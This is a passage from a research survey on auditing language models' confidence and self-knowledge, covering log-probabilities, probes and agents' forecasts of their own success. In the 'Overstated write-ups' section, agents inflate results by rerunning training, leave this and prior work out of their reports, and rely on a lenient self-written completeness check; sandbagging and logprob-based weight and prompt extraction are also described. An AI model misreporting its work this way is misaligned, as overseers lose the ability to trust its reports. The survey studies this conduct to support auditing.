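The log-probability that the auditor reads at the end covers only the last factor, $p(y \mid x, r)$, for the one chain the model sampled. Suppose 70% of a model's chains lead to Canberra as the capital and 30% lead to Sydney, and that after each chain the model gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. A single query then shows 0.99, whichever city the model names. The overall probability of "Canberra" is about 0.70, and the auditor can estimate this only by repeating the question many times.

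Log-probabilities barely reduce the number of repetitions needed. In this example, counting the answers in 20 runs gives a standard error of 0.103, and averaging the probability of "Canberra" over the same runs gives 0.100. The gain is small because nearly all the uncertainty is about which chain of reasoning the model will write, and the final token's probability contains almost no information about the chains it didn't write.

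### The same answer with a different score

Even without reasoning, a token probability depends on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured how much this matters when researchers compare token confidence with stated confidence. The study tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, for 20 combinations of 734 to 1,155 questions each. Every model gave a short guess and the probability that it was right. Kim and Kang then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the verdict of right or wrong fixed, and used forced decoding to read the answer's token confidence after different prompts. These included the bare question and the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

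| Score | Average level | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token confidence after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token confidence after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The two ECE figures for token confidence are almost the same, but they come from opposite errors. Token confidence was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. The gap between the ECE of stated confidence and that of token confidence averaged 0.304 after the bare question, and changing the prompt moved it by 0.287 on average, which is a large difference. In eight of the 20 combinations, the change reversed which measure had the lower ECE, and the statistical intervals supported all eight reversals.

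AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, rose in every combination when the researchers switched to the original prompt. Rescaling the scores can't raise AUROC, so the prompt changed which answers the model scored highest.

Most of this shift probably has little to do with confidence. A chat model often answers a bare question in a full sentence, so a one-word answer is an unlikely opening even if the model is fully confident in it. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation. Adding an instruction to give a short guess produced most of the change in AUROC. Between that prompt and the original one, the gap in ECE moved by only 0.113, and no reversal was statistically reliable. On multiple-choice questions, where the answer is one letter, the same confidence score always had the higher AUROC. An auditor who asks for short answers and reads their probabilities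 in the same conversation will avoid most of this problem.

With the scores read that way, token confidence was on average better than stated confidence by both measures. This result comes from small open models that answer without reasoning, although the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion parameters. Seemingly minor choices can matter too. After the bare question, requiring an exact match with the answer key instead of accepting near matches moved the gap in ECE by 0.181, while changing the formula for calibration error moved it by at most 0.027.

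Kim and Kang also tested something close to a text-only version of P(True), in which they supplied the answer and the model wrote only the probability. On average, the models gave the correct reference answer just 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer from another model, and in 22% of the pairs they gave it less. On one question set, the gap between two correct answers was larger than that average, with the reference form getting 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative name.

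### Newer models as judges

The case for token probabilities may be weaker for newer models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compares token-based scores with stated confidence in models that grade other texts. In G-Eval, the token-based method, the judge rates a text from 1 to 5, and the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. If a judge gives "3" a probability of 0.1, "4" 0.6 and "5" 0.3, the score is 4.2. In the other method, the judge states whether a text meets a standard and how confident it is, from 0 to 100. Hsiao's version of the prompt also includes a warning that the judge has been overconfident in the past and an instruction to argue for both verdicts before deciding.

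Hsiao could compare stated confidence with token-based scores only in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because GPT was the only leading commercial family that still returned log-probabilities across several releases. The models graded summaries that human experts had already rated. Stated confidence agreed more closely with the experts from one GPT release to the next, while the agreement of the token-based scores went up and down. In the two GPT-5 models, stated confidence also held up better than the token-based scores on qualities that the experts disagreed about, such as relevance.

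Grading someone else's summary is a different task from knowing whether one's own answer is right, and agreement with human ratings doesn't measure calibration. Hsiao did measure calibration on a separate set of tasks, in which the judge decided whether a text was faithful to its source. On those tasks, the extra instructions reduced the calibration error of stated confidence from 11.2% to 4.4% for GPT-4.1 and from 12.7% to 9.1% for GPT-5.4. That experiment didn't include token-based scores, so it cannot show which kind of confidence is better calibrated. The study is a good reason not to assume that results from 2023 still apply, but it doesn't settle the question for self-knowledge.

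A model's stated confidence could in principle contain information that its token probabilities lack. Hsiao cites work on open models by Kumaran and colleagues (2026), which suggests that stated confidence draws on an internal assessment of the answer rather than only restating the token probabilities.

### Token confidence in other languages

Terranova and colleagues found that stated confidence was less well calibrated outside English, and token confidence has a similar weakness. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested open models in English and 16 African languages. The main test has 500 multiple-choice questions per language, professionally translated from English. Across seven models, token confidence had an AUROC of 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages (0.5 is chance).

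The models also got more questions wrong in the African languages, so the gap might only mean that confidence works badly on hard questions. To check this, Grimbly dropped the easier English questions until English accuracy fell to the African level. The gap almost disappeared, because the models' confidence also ranked answers poorly on the remaining English questions. Grimbly then compared the languages on questions of equal difficulty, measured by how many other models failed them in English, and most of the gap remained. But the models were still less accurate in the African languages at nearly every level of difficulty, so the remaining gap could come from weaker self-knowledge or from the questions being harder for the models in those languages.

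If a model answers the questions it is most confident about first and stops when its error rate would exceed its error rate in English, it could answer only 7.6% of the questions in the African languages. Recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the confidence numbers without changing their order. Stated confidence was no substitute for token confidence, and it was worse calibrated in the African languages, though not in English.

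### Which APIs still return log-probabilities

Providers' documentation and developers' reports show that access to log-probabilities has narrowed. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. Anthropic also runs an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the two log-probability settings as "ignored". An auditor who requests log-probabilities there gets a normal reply without them and no error message.

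*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reported that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had returned them and then abruptly stopped. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug or deliberate. A reply on Google's forum, apparently from staff, said that it was working as intended and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply gave no reason and did not mention Gemini 4.

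Reports conflict on whether OpenAI's GPT-5 series returns log-probabilities, apparently because it does so only when reasoning is switched off, which GPT-5.1 and later models in the series allow. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer said that log-probabilities had never been available for any reasoning model. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers got them from GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4, though requests for more than one alternative per token often ended in a server error. Even with reasoning off, log-probabilities can be missing. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported that GPT-5.1 returned them for ordinary text but returned an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format.

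For the newer models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* requires developers to remove the log-probability and temperature settings from their requests unless the reasoning effort is set to "none". Without the temperature setting, an auditor who falls back on repeated sampling can't choose the temperature. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept "none". Neither do GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, so under the same rule they should not return log-probabilities.

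| Models | Log-probabilities through the public API | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, all models | No | Hsiao; Anthropic |
| Gemini 3.X | No longer | Reply to J_Kvt |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | Yes, up to 20 alternatives per token | Hsiao |
| GPT-5 | No | Hsiao |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | In some configurations, up to 5 alternatives | Hsiao |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning switched off | OpenAI |
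| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Apparently not | OpenAI |

The models in the third row from the bottom reason by default, so an auditor who turns reasoning off to get log-probabilities is testing a version that most customers don't use, and its calibration may be different.

Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and read all of its token probabilities and activations. Access through hosted services varies. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent a test request to every endpoint (one model as served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, including those for all of xAI's models on the service at the time.

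### Why providers withhold them

The providers don't explain the restrictions in their notices, but research suggests some motives. Log-probabilities reveal details about a model that its owner may want to keep secret. Chauvin and colleagues note that work by Finlayson and colleagues and by Carlini and colleagues showed in 2024 that log-probabilities can leak a model's hidden dimension (the length of its internal lists of numbers) and its last layer of weights.

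The attack works because the model's last step is a matrix multiplication, $z = Wh$. The vector $h$ holds the final activations, perhaps a few thousand of them, and $z$ holds a logit for every token in the vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 in all. Across all prompts, $z$ can vary in only as many independent directions as $h$ has entries. An outsider who collects the logits for enough prompts can count those directions to find the hidden dimension (the length of $h$), and can then reconstruct $W$ up to a change of coordinates. Log-probabilities are the logits minus a constant, so they work nearly as well. Morris and colleagues found in 2023 that attackers can also use log-probabilities to reconstruct a hidden prompt.

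Providers may also worry that sharing token probabilities makes their models easier to copy. A competitor who trains a model on a rival's answers learns more per query from the probabilities of 20 alternatives than from one sampled word. A provider could also reasonably argue that when a model reasons before it answers, the final token's probability would mislead developers who took it for the model's confidence.

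### Detecting silent changes

Auditors can also use log-probabilities to check whether a model has changed since they tested it. Calibration can change from one version to the next, so an audit result applies only to the version tested. A provider can change a model without changing its name, for example by training it further or compressing it to save money.

Chauvin and colleagues built a cheap test for such changes. The auditor sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in return, and records the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These fluctuate a little from request to request, because the provider's hardware processes many users' requests together, so the auditor repeats the query and averages. Later the auditor does the same again and compares the two sets of averages $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ over all $k$ tokens that appeared:

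$$S = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \bigl|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\bigr|$$

To judge whether $S$ is too large to be chance, the auditor pools the two batches, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a split gives a difference at least as large as $S$.

The researchers tried this on 290 altered versions of five small open models and compared it with two text-only methods. One compares the wording of replies to 25 prompts, and the other compares scores on 100 algebra questions.

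| Method | AUROC for telling changed from unchanged models | Smallest share of deleted weights it reliably detected | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.92 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.88 | 6% | $332 |
| Wording of replies | 0.67 | 50% | $146 |

A text-only auditor who can afford the algebra questions does nearly as well overall as one who uses log-probabilities, and the intervals for the top two methods overlap. Log-probabilities cost less and could reveal changes as small as a single step of further training.

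The team then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. All but three affected open-weight models, where users might expect the most stability. The researchers could not confirm the changes. When they asked about some of them, two providers declined to give details and two did not reply. The test also can't distinguish an altered model from new software or hardware, and a determined provider could recognise the test query and send back stored numbers. For an auditor, an alarm is mainly a reason to repeat the calibration test.

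### Probes

An auditor with white-box access, or with a suitable selection of activations, can skip the model's output and look for signs of error in the computation. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. The auditor collects answers from the model, marks each one right or wrong, and records the activations $h$ at some point in the computation. In the simplest kind of probe, training then finds a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ such that

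$$\hat p(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

is high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model itself stays unchanged. Afterwards the auditor applies the probe to new answers whose correctness isn't known.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, tested whether a probe detects errors that the model's output doesn't reveal. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters attempted maths problems from two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH. The researchers then asked in a prompt whether each solution was correct, and scored it by the probability of "YES" relative to "NO", a reworded version of P(True). From the same prompt they recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They trained the probe on the heads whose activations best separated right from wrong solutions in the training data.

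They then asked how many errors a human reviewer would catch by checking the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. The reviewer would catch more errors using the probe than using the token score in all six combinations of model and collection. The difference ranged from 1.3 to 22.5 percentage points of all errors, with a median of 7.4.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a reviewer has time to check 50. If the reviewer would find 30 of the errors (15%) using the token score, they would find about 45 using a probe with the median advantage. The error rate among the unchecked answers would fall from 17.9% to 16.3%. This is a gain for the same amount of work, but with so few reviews, most errors would go unchecked either way.

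AUROC can miss a gain of this kind. Gulati and Wunder prove that, for a given share of wrong answers, AUROC depends only on the average proportion of errors caught across all amounts of review, from none to all. A reviewer who can check only one answer in twenty cares about the proportion caught at 5% review. For one of the models on GSM8K, the difference in AUROC between the probe and the token score was too small to be conclusive, but at 5% review the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors.

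Unlike the token score, the probe was trained on hundreds or thousands of marked answers of the same kind, so part of its lead may come from that training rather than from the activations themselves. A text-only auditor could also train a classifier on marked answers, using the words of the question and the solution, or measure how often sampled answers agree, but the main comparison included neither method. When the scores were used to decide which problems the model should attempt again, the probe beat the token score only for the model that was worse at judging its own work. That suggests a probe may add less when a model already judges its own work well.

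Probes also transferred badly between the two collections. For every model, the AUROC on each collection was lower when the probe had been trained on the other. The two set-ups also differed in numerical precision and in how long the models' solutions could be, so the subject matter may not be the only cause. An auditor would need fresh marked answers for each kind of task, and a new validation whenever the provider updates the model.

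It is also unclear whether the probe detects a solution's correctness or the model's own opinion of it. The probe was trained on correctness, but Gulati and Wunder point out that the two usually agree. If the probe detects the model's opinion, it is a more sensitive measure of confidence than the token score. If it detects correctness, the activations contain evidence of errors that the model doesn't use in its verdict, and asking the model how sure it is would not reveal that evidence.

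## Does a model know which tasks it can do?

Many models now work as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and reading the results. Before handing over such a task, a user would like to know whether the model can finish it. An auditor can ask the model for its probability of success before it starts, partway through, and after it has finished but before anyone has checked the result.

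An auditor can test all three with text alone, by comparing the stated probabilities with the outcomes over many tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines what an agent's confidence $c_t$ at step $t$ should match:

$$c_t \approx P(Y=1 \mid h_t)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the agent eventually solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and $h_t$ is everything the agent has seen up to step $t$. The definition uses eventual success because a long task can be solved in many ways, so it is often unclear whether a single step was right.

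If an auditor shows a reasoning model a short programming task and asks only for the probability that it will succeed, the model can solve the task in its hidden reasoning and then report how good the solution looks. The auditor can't tell from the reply whether the model forecast its success or judged a finished solution. Switching reasoning off avoids the problem, but some current models, such as GPT-6 Astra, don't allow it. Auditors can instead set tasks that the model can't finish by reasoning alone, because it has to run commands and see what they return.

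### Forecasts on short tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, used both approaches. Their first experiment covered 1,140 short Python tasks, with reasoning switched off. In the prompt, they told the model not to solve the problem, warned that a wrong prediction of success could lead to "a very costly mistake", and asked only for a percentage. The same model attempted the task in a separate conversation.

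Every model from the Llama, GPT and Claude families overestimated its success rate, despite the warning. Most were still better than chance, as measured by AUROC, at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. In the Claude family, more capable models were less overconfident and seemed to distinguish these tasks better, but most of them had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no trend in overconfidence.

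An outsider can repeat this test with little equipment or time. The researchers queried the models through commercial APIs from a 2021 laptop, and each run took half an hour or less.

### Forecasts with money at stake

The second experiment tested whether models act on their forecasts and learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one Python task. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and declining cost nothing. The model stated its probability of success and its decision in the same reply. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the conversation.

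The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. They used all 512 possible sequences of nine tasks, with each task either solvable or unsolvable. They adjusted the task set slightly for two models released later, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model that accepted every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract.

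GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose, although its forecasts did not get better at separating solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

Profit can rise in this way if a model overestimates its chances of success but ranks the contracts in roughly the right order. Suppose a model declines the half of the contracts it is least sure of and can solve 70% of the rest. It earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = $0.20 per contract offered, while accepting every contract would earn nothing. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved mainly by declining more often.

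Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above the true rate of 50%. This is partly understandable for the more selective models, which saw outcomes only for the contracts they accepted. A model that chose well would have succeeded on more than half of those.

The models' decisions were close to rational, given their inflated forecasts. Nearly all of a model's choices fitted a simple rule, which was to accept when the forecast was above some threshold and decline otherwise. The threshold could depend on the model's winnings so far. From the thresholds, Barkan and colleagues worked out how much each model seemed to value money. At the threshold $p_T$, a model with winnings $w$ should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so

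$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w),$$

where $u$ is the value of a given amount of winnings. For example, take a model with no winnings and a threshold of 0.70. If $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, then $u(-1)=-0.70/0.30\approx-2.3$, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were averse to risk in this sense. They took bad contracts because their forecasts were too high, and a small drop in those forecasts made them decline many more.

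The fit between the models' forecasts and decisions suggests that the stated percentages have some bearing on how the models behave. However, each model wrote its percentage immediately before its decision, and the two might have agreed less if the researchers had asked for them separately.

Forecasting ability also matters for sandbagging, which means deliberately scoring below one's real ability on a test. To reach a chosen score, a model must accurately predict which questions it can solve. Suppose it aims for 50 out of 100 by attempting 50 questions it expects to get right and failing the rest on purpose. If it solves only 35 of the 50, it scores 15 points below its target. Barkan and colleagues expected the models of 2025 to undershoot by a large and probably detectable margin.

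### Updates during long tasks

The third experiment used 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls and gave a new probability of success after every one. The first estimate wasn't strictly a forecast, because the model had already made one tool call. After submitting its repair, the model gave a final judgement.

For most of the ten models, the estimates did not improve as the models learned more about each task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, and all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, meaning how well their confidence separated successes from failures. But their confidence also rose gradually on tasks they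 went on to fail, and discrimination fell below its starting level. It recovered in several Sonnet models when they were asked to reflect on the finished repair. The final judgement discriminated significantly better than the first estimate in only four of the ten models. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

### Judging finished work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. One agent did the work, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the probability of success. Before the work, the second agent could read the code but not run or change it. During the work it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change. In another condition, it had instructions to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

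| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before | Three-quarters through | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The numbers in brackets are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. After finishing a run, Gemini estimated 77% when the actual figure was 22%, which is the study's most striking post-run result. Its forecast before the run was even further off, at 99%.

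Doubt during the work wasn't much use either, because confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failed ones for both GPT and Claude. Claude's average estimate fell to 17% and then jumped to 61% once the assessor saw a finished change. The assessors may simply have reacted to the work being unfinished.

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, although they had less information beforehand. The differences are too small to be reliable with 100 tasks, but a finished change can mislead an assessor, as it did in a task involving a web browser's dark mode. The assessor gave a 45% chance of success before the work, because the agent would need the exact name of a setting. Afterwards it judged the logic sound and gave 82%, but the change had failed.

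*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides similar evidence from exam questions. Asking models for their confidence and their answer in separate prompts significantly reduced overconfidence.

Looking for bugs lowered all three models' estimates, but for different reasons. GPT's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points on both good and bad changes, so the search gave the auditor no new information about which changes would fail. An auditor with a record of GPT's past estimates and results could have corrected its overconfidence much more accurately with a formula. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on changes that had failed and 8 points on the others, while Gemini's fell by 18 and 5. This suggests that the search found real faults, though neither difference was statistically significant. The search more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to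 $0.52.

### Later models

These models are now one or more generations old, and findings about language models often don't last. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited claims on 20 models released up to September 2026. The original effect had largely disappeared for 44% of the claims and weakened for another 34%.

Some open-weight models from 2026 still make overconfident forecasts. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chance of completing tasks on a computer's command line, given only the task description. On the easier of two task sets, the average forecast was too high by 13 points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder set, all three lowered their forecasts, but their success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2, the strongest of the three, had the smallest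 gap on both sets. This fits the idea that better models forecast better, but three models are too few to establish a trend.

### Overstated write-ups

When an agent finishes a research project, it usually judges the work in a written report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research organisation Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method, giving each model 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human one that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

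Both models reported better results than that, having repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a higher score. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out. Both models also described their methods at length without making clear that the methods had little effect or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye note that the reports contained no direct falsehoods.

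The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeated runs would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described its own runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. Here the report left out information that was in the model's working notes, whereas an overconfident forecast can come from ignorance. An auditor who received only the report would have had to rerun the experiments to discover the problem. Where a company hides the reasoning, an auditor has only the record of commands and results.

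That record can be enough. GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on more recent data, did better on the same task. In its report, it presented the method without mentioning the human invention, even though it had searched the project's code for that invention's name.

Larger tests have found the same problem. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had nine agents write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, on questions chosen by the original authors. Of the 135 resulting papers, 114 failed an integrity check, where one violation was enough to fail. The most common faults were papers that didn't match their own code (90), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work that nobody had done (68). GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead may be partly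 due to a bias towards its own papers. Queen and Zou found that models' preference for their own output is one of the few effects that have grown stronger.

Some false reports came from careless checking. The researchers read 64 of the agents' work records and found overly lenient checks in 58. In one case, Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them off the schedule. It then wrote a program that checked for missing results against that same schedule. The program reported 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on it in later reviews. An auditor would have found the gap by comparing the results with the original plan, but not by asking the agent whether it had finished, because it would have given the same wrong answer.

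### Saying "I don't know"

On factual questions, a model that knows its limits should sometimes decline to answer. This is the same decision as declining a contract. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs $c$ points and "I don't know" earns nothing, then a model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

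The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 90% with a penalty of nine. If the auditor doesn't state a penalty, each model has to choose its own threshold, and two models with equal self-knowledge may decline at very different rates.

A model could avoid all wrong answers by never answering, so an auditor who counts wrong answers should also find out what the model would have said when it declined. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions, gets 56 right, and declines the other 30. The auditor then makes it guess on those 30. If it gets six of them right, its accuracy is 80% on the questions it chose to answer and 20% on the ones it declined, so it tended to decline questions it would have got wrong. If it gets 24 right, its accuracy is 80% on both sets, so its choice of which questions to decline was unrelated to what it knew.

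An auditor can also ask a model directly about its knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) gives a model a question and then, in a separate turn, requires a yes-or-no judgment of whether it could have answered correctly. The separate turn is meant to keep the reasoning behind the answer from influencing the self-assessment. But if the earlier answer is still in the conversation, the model can reread it, so a fresh conversation would be a cleaner test.

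An outside model with access to another model's past results may be better than that model at deciding when it should abstain. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained the small open model Qwen3-8B on marked answers from eight models, with thousands of examples from each. On a general-knowledge exam, the trained model predicted whether Llama3-70B's answers were right with an AUROC 0.265 higher than Llama's own confidence did. A text-only auditor could use this method, because the outside model needs only the questions, the other model's answers and the marks.

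### Hard for this model, or hard for anyone?

A model can correctly forecast that it will fail a task without any self-knowledge if the task looks hard to everyone. Barkan and colleagues' contracts are an extreme case, because every model had solved all the solvable tasks and failed all the others. A model that could tell easy tasks from hard ones could have predicted every result, even if it knew nothing about itself. In the first experiment, the models' results differed on up to 676 of the 1,140 tasks, and forecasts on those tasks would be better evidence of self-knowledge.

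Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks. Both solve 50, both fail 30, only A solves another ten, and only B solves the last ten. A forecaster gives a high probability of success to the tasks both solve, a low one to the tasks both fail, and the same middling one to the other 20. Its AUROC for model A would be 0.98, even though its forecasts don't distinguish A from B. On the 20 tasks where A and B differ, its AUROC would be 0.50.

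To look for self-knowledge, an auditor can ask model B to forecast model A's results, then compare these forecasts with A's own on the tasks where the two models differ. If B does as well as A, A's forecasts may still be useful, but they give no evidence of privileged access. If A does better, it probably has some information about itself that B lacks. If B does better, it may simply know more about the subject. When Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to mark Llama's answers, Qwen did better, probably because it knew more of the correct ones.

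When Xiao and colleagues hid the answers, Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. They take this as a sign that models have little private knowledge of their own correctness. But Llama got 78.3% of the exam right, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate, and these two figures can't show whether models have such knowledge.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own activations predict its correctness better than another model's do, including on questions where the models differ. They took activations from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters as each model read a question, before it answered, and trained probes on them to predict whether a given model would get the question right. Across all questions, probes on another model's activations usually did about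 as well as probes on the model's own, because any two models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of the questions. Where only one of the two was right, probes on the model's own activations had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in maths. This may be because success on a factual question depends on what a particular model has memorised, while a maths problem is hard for most models for the same reasons.

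The probes show that the information is present in a model, but not that the model would use it when asked for a forecast. The forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues collected before the work began suggest that models are optimistic in much the same way. In 87% of cases, their three models agreed on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. However, Liu and colleagues cite work by Ackerman in which models could sometimes predict their own answers and use those predictions.

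On long tasks, an agent that has been working for 60 steps is more likely to have a hard task, so a model that lowered its confidence with every step could appear to predict failure. An auditor can rule out both task difficulty and step count as explanations by running the same task many times and comparing updates at the same step. If confidence is still higher in the runs that go on to succeed, it reflects something about how each attempt is going.

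## Do models describe themselves consistently, and does consistency mean accuracy?

A forecast of success is easy to check because the model either solves the task or doesn't. Many other self-reports are vaguer, such as a model's description of itself as cautious, brief or willing to disagree with users. Researchers often collect such descriptions with personality questionnaires written for people.

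Psychologists judge a questionnaire by its reliability and its validity. A model's self-report is reliable if the model gives the same answer when an auditor repeats the question, rewords it, reorders the options or opens a new session. It is valid if the answer matches the model's behaviour. A self-report can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model might call itself cautious with money in 20 out of 20 conversations, but recommend a speculative investment over a savings account in each of 20 other conversations where users ask it to choose between the two.

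An inconsistent self-report, on the other hand, can't be very accurate. If the model always recommended the investment but described itself as cautious in half the conversations and bold in the other half, half of those descriptions would be wrong.

Self-ratings can also be valid for comparing models but not for describing any one of them. Suppose three models rate their own caution at 5, 6 and 7 out of 7, and their behaviour earns scores of 2, 3 and 4 on the same scale. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so a buyer could use the self-ratings to identify the most cautious model. But each model overrates itself by three points, which would mislead someone auditing only one of them.

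### Variations to run

An auditor with text-only access can test reliability by changing one feature of the question at a time.

| Variation | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Repeat the question in fresh conversations | Random variation between replies |
| Reword it without changing the meaning | Dependence on one particular sentence |
| Reverse the order of the options | A preference for a position in the list |
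| Ask about the opposite trait | A tendency to agree, or disagree, with anything |
| Add "it depends" and "does not apply to me" | Answers given only because the format forced a choice |
| Switch to another language | Self-descriptions that hold in one language only |
| Describe a concrete situation | General claims that don't carry over to particular cases |
| Ask how a typical person would answer | Statements the model makes about others but not about itself |
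| Repeat the test months later | Changes to the model |

Wording affects both self-descriptions and stated confidence, but self-descriptions have no answer key to reveal the problem. In one simple check, *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) lists the possible answers from "Very much like me" down to "Not like me at all", then repeats the question with the list reversed.

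Allowing a model to answer "it depends" can change how consistent it appears. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, to rank 16 values for each model. They compared this ranking with a second one, based on the model's choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. When it could call a pair of values equal or say that it depended, and the researchers dropped those answers, the correlation rose to about 0.7. The remaining answers probably reflected the model's firmer preferences.

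But when models could take the same way out in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to zero or below for many of them, because those models made too few clear choices to rank. A report on whether a model's stated values match its choices therefore has to specify which answers the model could give.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

People tend to agree with a statement whatever it asserts, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate of around 10% for this effect. Models can be biased towards either "yes" or "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an experiment with 37,975 question variations in which models leaned towards "no" in English. Its own tests found some models strongly biased towards "yes" and others towards "no".

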